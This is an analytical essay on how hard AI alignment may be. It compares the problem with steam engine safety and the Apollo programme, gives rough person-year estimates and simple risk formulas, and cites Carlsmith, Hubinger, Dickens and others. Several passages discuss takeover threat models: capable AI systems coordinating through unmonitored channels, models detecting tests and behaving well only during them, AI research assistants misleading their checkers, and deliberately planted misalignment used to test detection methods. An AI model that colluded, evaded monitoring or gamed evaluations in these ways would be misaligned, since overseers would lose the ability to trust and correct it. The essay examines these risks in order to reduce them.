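People may be able to keep any single system from becoming powerful enough to take over. But the natural way to restrain one very capable system is to use others, for example to defend against its hacking or to check its work. Those systems might then be able to take over if they cooperated. Carlsmith suggests preventing them from coordinating, perhaps by denying them channels that people can't monitor, though he expects this to get difficult as they become more capable. They might also all try to seize power at about the same time without agreeing to, for instance during a war. If the attempts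 were months apart, people would have time to deal with one before the next.

There could also be several critical tries. A long comment on Yudkowsky's essay points out that each generation of AI may build the next, and that an aligned generation could still produce a misaligned successor. If the chances of catastrophe at each step are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and the steps are independent, then

chance of getting through all of them = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × …

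If each step carries a one-in-three risk of failure, the chance of getting through two steps is 44 per cent, and through five it is 13 per cent. But if the risk starts at one in three and halves at every step, the chance of getting through them all never falls below about 47 per cent, however many there are. So improving AI indefinitely need not be fatal if each generation makes the next one safer quickly enough.

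### From the steam engine to Apollo

Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a diagram of how difficult alignment might be, with five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the mathematical question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Hubinger thinks alignment would be at the easy end if developers only had to train away faults they can detect, but he considers Apollo-level difficulty still very possible.

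In 2026, another alignment researcher asked chatbots to estimate how many years of full-time work each task in the diagram had taken.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| All the rocketry leading up to Apollo, and Apollo itself | About 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, 2001 to 2026 | 3,600 to 27,000 |

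The researcher guessed that alignment was 10 to 20 per cent done, which puts it between the steam engine and Apollo. The total follows from

total work = work so far / share completed

If 10,000 person-years of work have been done so far, which is roughly the middle of the range, the total would be 50,000 to 100,000. The full range for the total is 18,000 to 270,000, and the low end is no more than steam engine safety took.

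These figures are very rough. The two chatbots' estimates of the work done so far differed so much that some of their ranges did not overlap. The steam figure covers only safety work, while the Apollo figure covers everything. The researcher describes the share completed as a gut feeling, and the answer depends heavily on it. If alignment were only 0.3 per cent done, the same calculation would make it as big as Apollo.

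The estimate is more useful as a warning about time. The field has been growing by about 20 per cent a year. If that continues, in five years people will have done about two and a half times as much work as they have now, which would take alignment from 10 per cent done to 25, or from 20 to 50. Growth of 50 per cent a year would raise these figures to about 40 and 80 per cent. Neither rate would complete the work in that time, though the calculation leaves out most of what AI might contribute.

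### Why an easy problem could still be fatal

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, thinks people would not be safe even if alignment were easy. In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, he imagines someone in 1765 who must build a steam-powered vehicle and will die if it has a serious fault. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built one in 1769 without brakes, because earlier steam engines had only pumped water and never needed them. He is said to have crashed it into a wall. Brakes are not hard to invent, but Cugnot had no earlier steam vehicle from which to learn that he needed them.

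A commenter replied that if alignment methods fail on superintelligence, then alignment was harder than the steam engine after all. The disagreement is partly about the word "harder", because Olah's diagram could measure either how much work a problem takes or how forgiving it is of mistakes. The person-year figures measure only work. Engineers made steam engines safe after many boilers had exploded and killed people, so their 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work drew on those failures. The same amount of work might not have been enough without those lessons.

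Dickens also objects more generally to using AI to solve alignment. The companies don't know how hard the problem is, they plan to solve it by a method nobody has used before, and failure could kill everyone. He thinks this combination is unacceptable whatever the technical details. He compares it to planning a Moon landing before anyone has invented metalworking, and being reassured by a switch from maple rockets to oak ones.

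Dickens adds that a problem of unknown difficulty is always harder than people think. That has not always been true, since the Wrights built their engine in six weeks and sequencing became cheaper than the genome project had planned. But his main objection doesn't depend on this claim. None of the bets in the table combined all three of his conditions. Emergency cooling came closest, but even a terrible reactor accident would have left most of the country able to learn from it.

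The scale of the harm also affects how much risk is reasonable. NASA accepted a 1 in 10 chance of losing an Apollo crew, but the crew were three volunteers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the AI researcher David Dalrymple finds current models better aligned than he had expected. The low end of his range for the risk of an existential catastrophe is still 5 per cent, which is half the Apollo risk but would fall on everybody.

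The best defence of the companies is that a rival would otherwise build superintelligence less carefully. Dickens understands this argument but rejects it. He says companies that believe it should state plainly that their plan is frighteningly risky and that they would prefer a worldwide halt. Amodei's November essay rejects a halt and does not meet this standard.

### Where the comparison breaks down

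The strongest reason to be more hopeful than the history suggests is that AI can help with the research. A half-built rocket engine could not help design its own injector. But AI also speeds up the research that makes models more capable. Suppose dangerous systems are *T* years away at today's pace, and AI makes capability research *c* times as fast and alignment research *a* times as fast. The alignment work that people and AI complete before those systems arrive is then worth

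*T* × *a* / *c*

years at today's pace. If *T* is 10, *a* is 3 and *c* is 5, it is worth only 6 years, so AI has made things worse even though alignment research goes three times as fast. If *a* is 5 and *c* is 3, it is worth almost 17. Capability research has more goals that agents can measure, so *c* may well be larger at first. Companies can partly correct this by giving more of their agents and computing power to alignment.

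Testing is harder than in the historical cases because a model may notice that it is being tested. The comment on Yudkowsky's essay about repeated critical tries also points out that a rocket can't tell whether it is carrying an astronaut or a dummy of the same weight. Companies have occasionally built machines to cheat on tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, which researchers exposed by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. AI developers can similarly study models during everyday work, but they can't safely wait to see what a very capable model does with a real chance to take over. Hubinger hopes that researchers can instead look inside a model, since a more capable one may be better at acting well in a test without being better at hiding its thoughts.

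Competition gives AI companies more to lose by waiting than most of the earlier projects had. The Manhattan Project also raced a rival, but Germany turned out to be far from building a bomb, whereas the leading AI companies are within months of each other. The same comment describes war games in which the players' AI systems asked for time to align their successors, and the chief executives refused because a competitor might get ahead. War games show only what people do while playing a role, but a real chief executive would face stronger pressure.

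The most unusual difficulty is that the AI doing the research also needs checking. NIF's faulty simulations are a mild precedent, but they had no goals, so they could not deliberately mislead anyone. Hubinger supports using AI to do the research but warns that aligning it may require solving some of the hard problems.

One of his suggestions is that researchers deliberately train a model to be misaligned and then test whether their methods can detect and fix the misalignment. Because they planted the fault, they know what the methods should find. The F-1's engineers did something similar when they set off explosive charges in a running engine, but they knew from earlier failures what a dangerous pressure wave looked like. Nobody has yet seen the kind of misalignment that would matter most.
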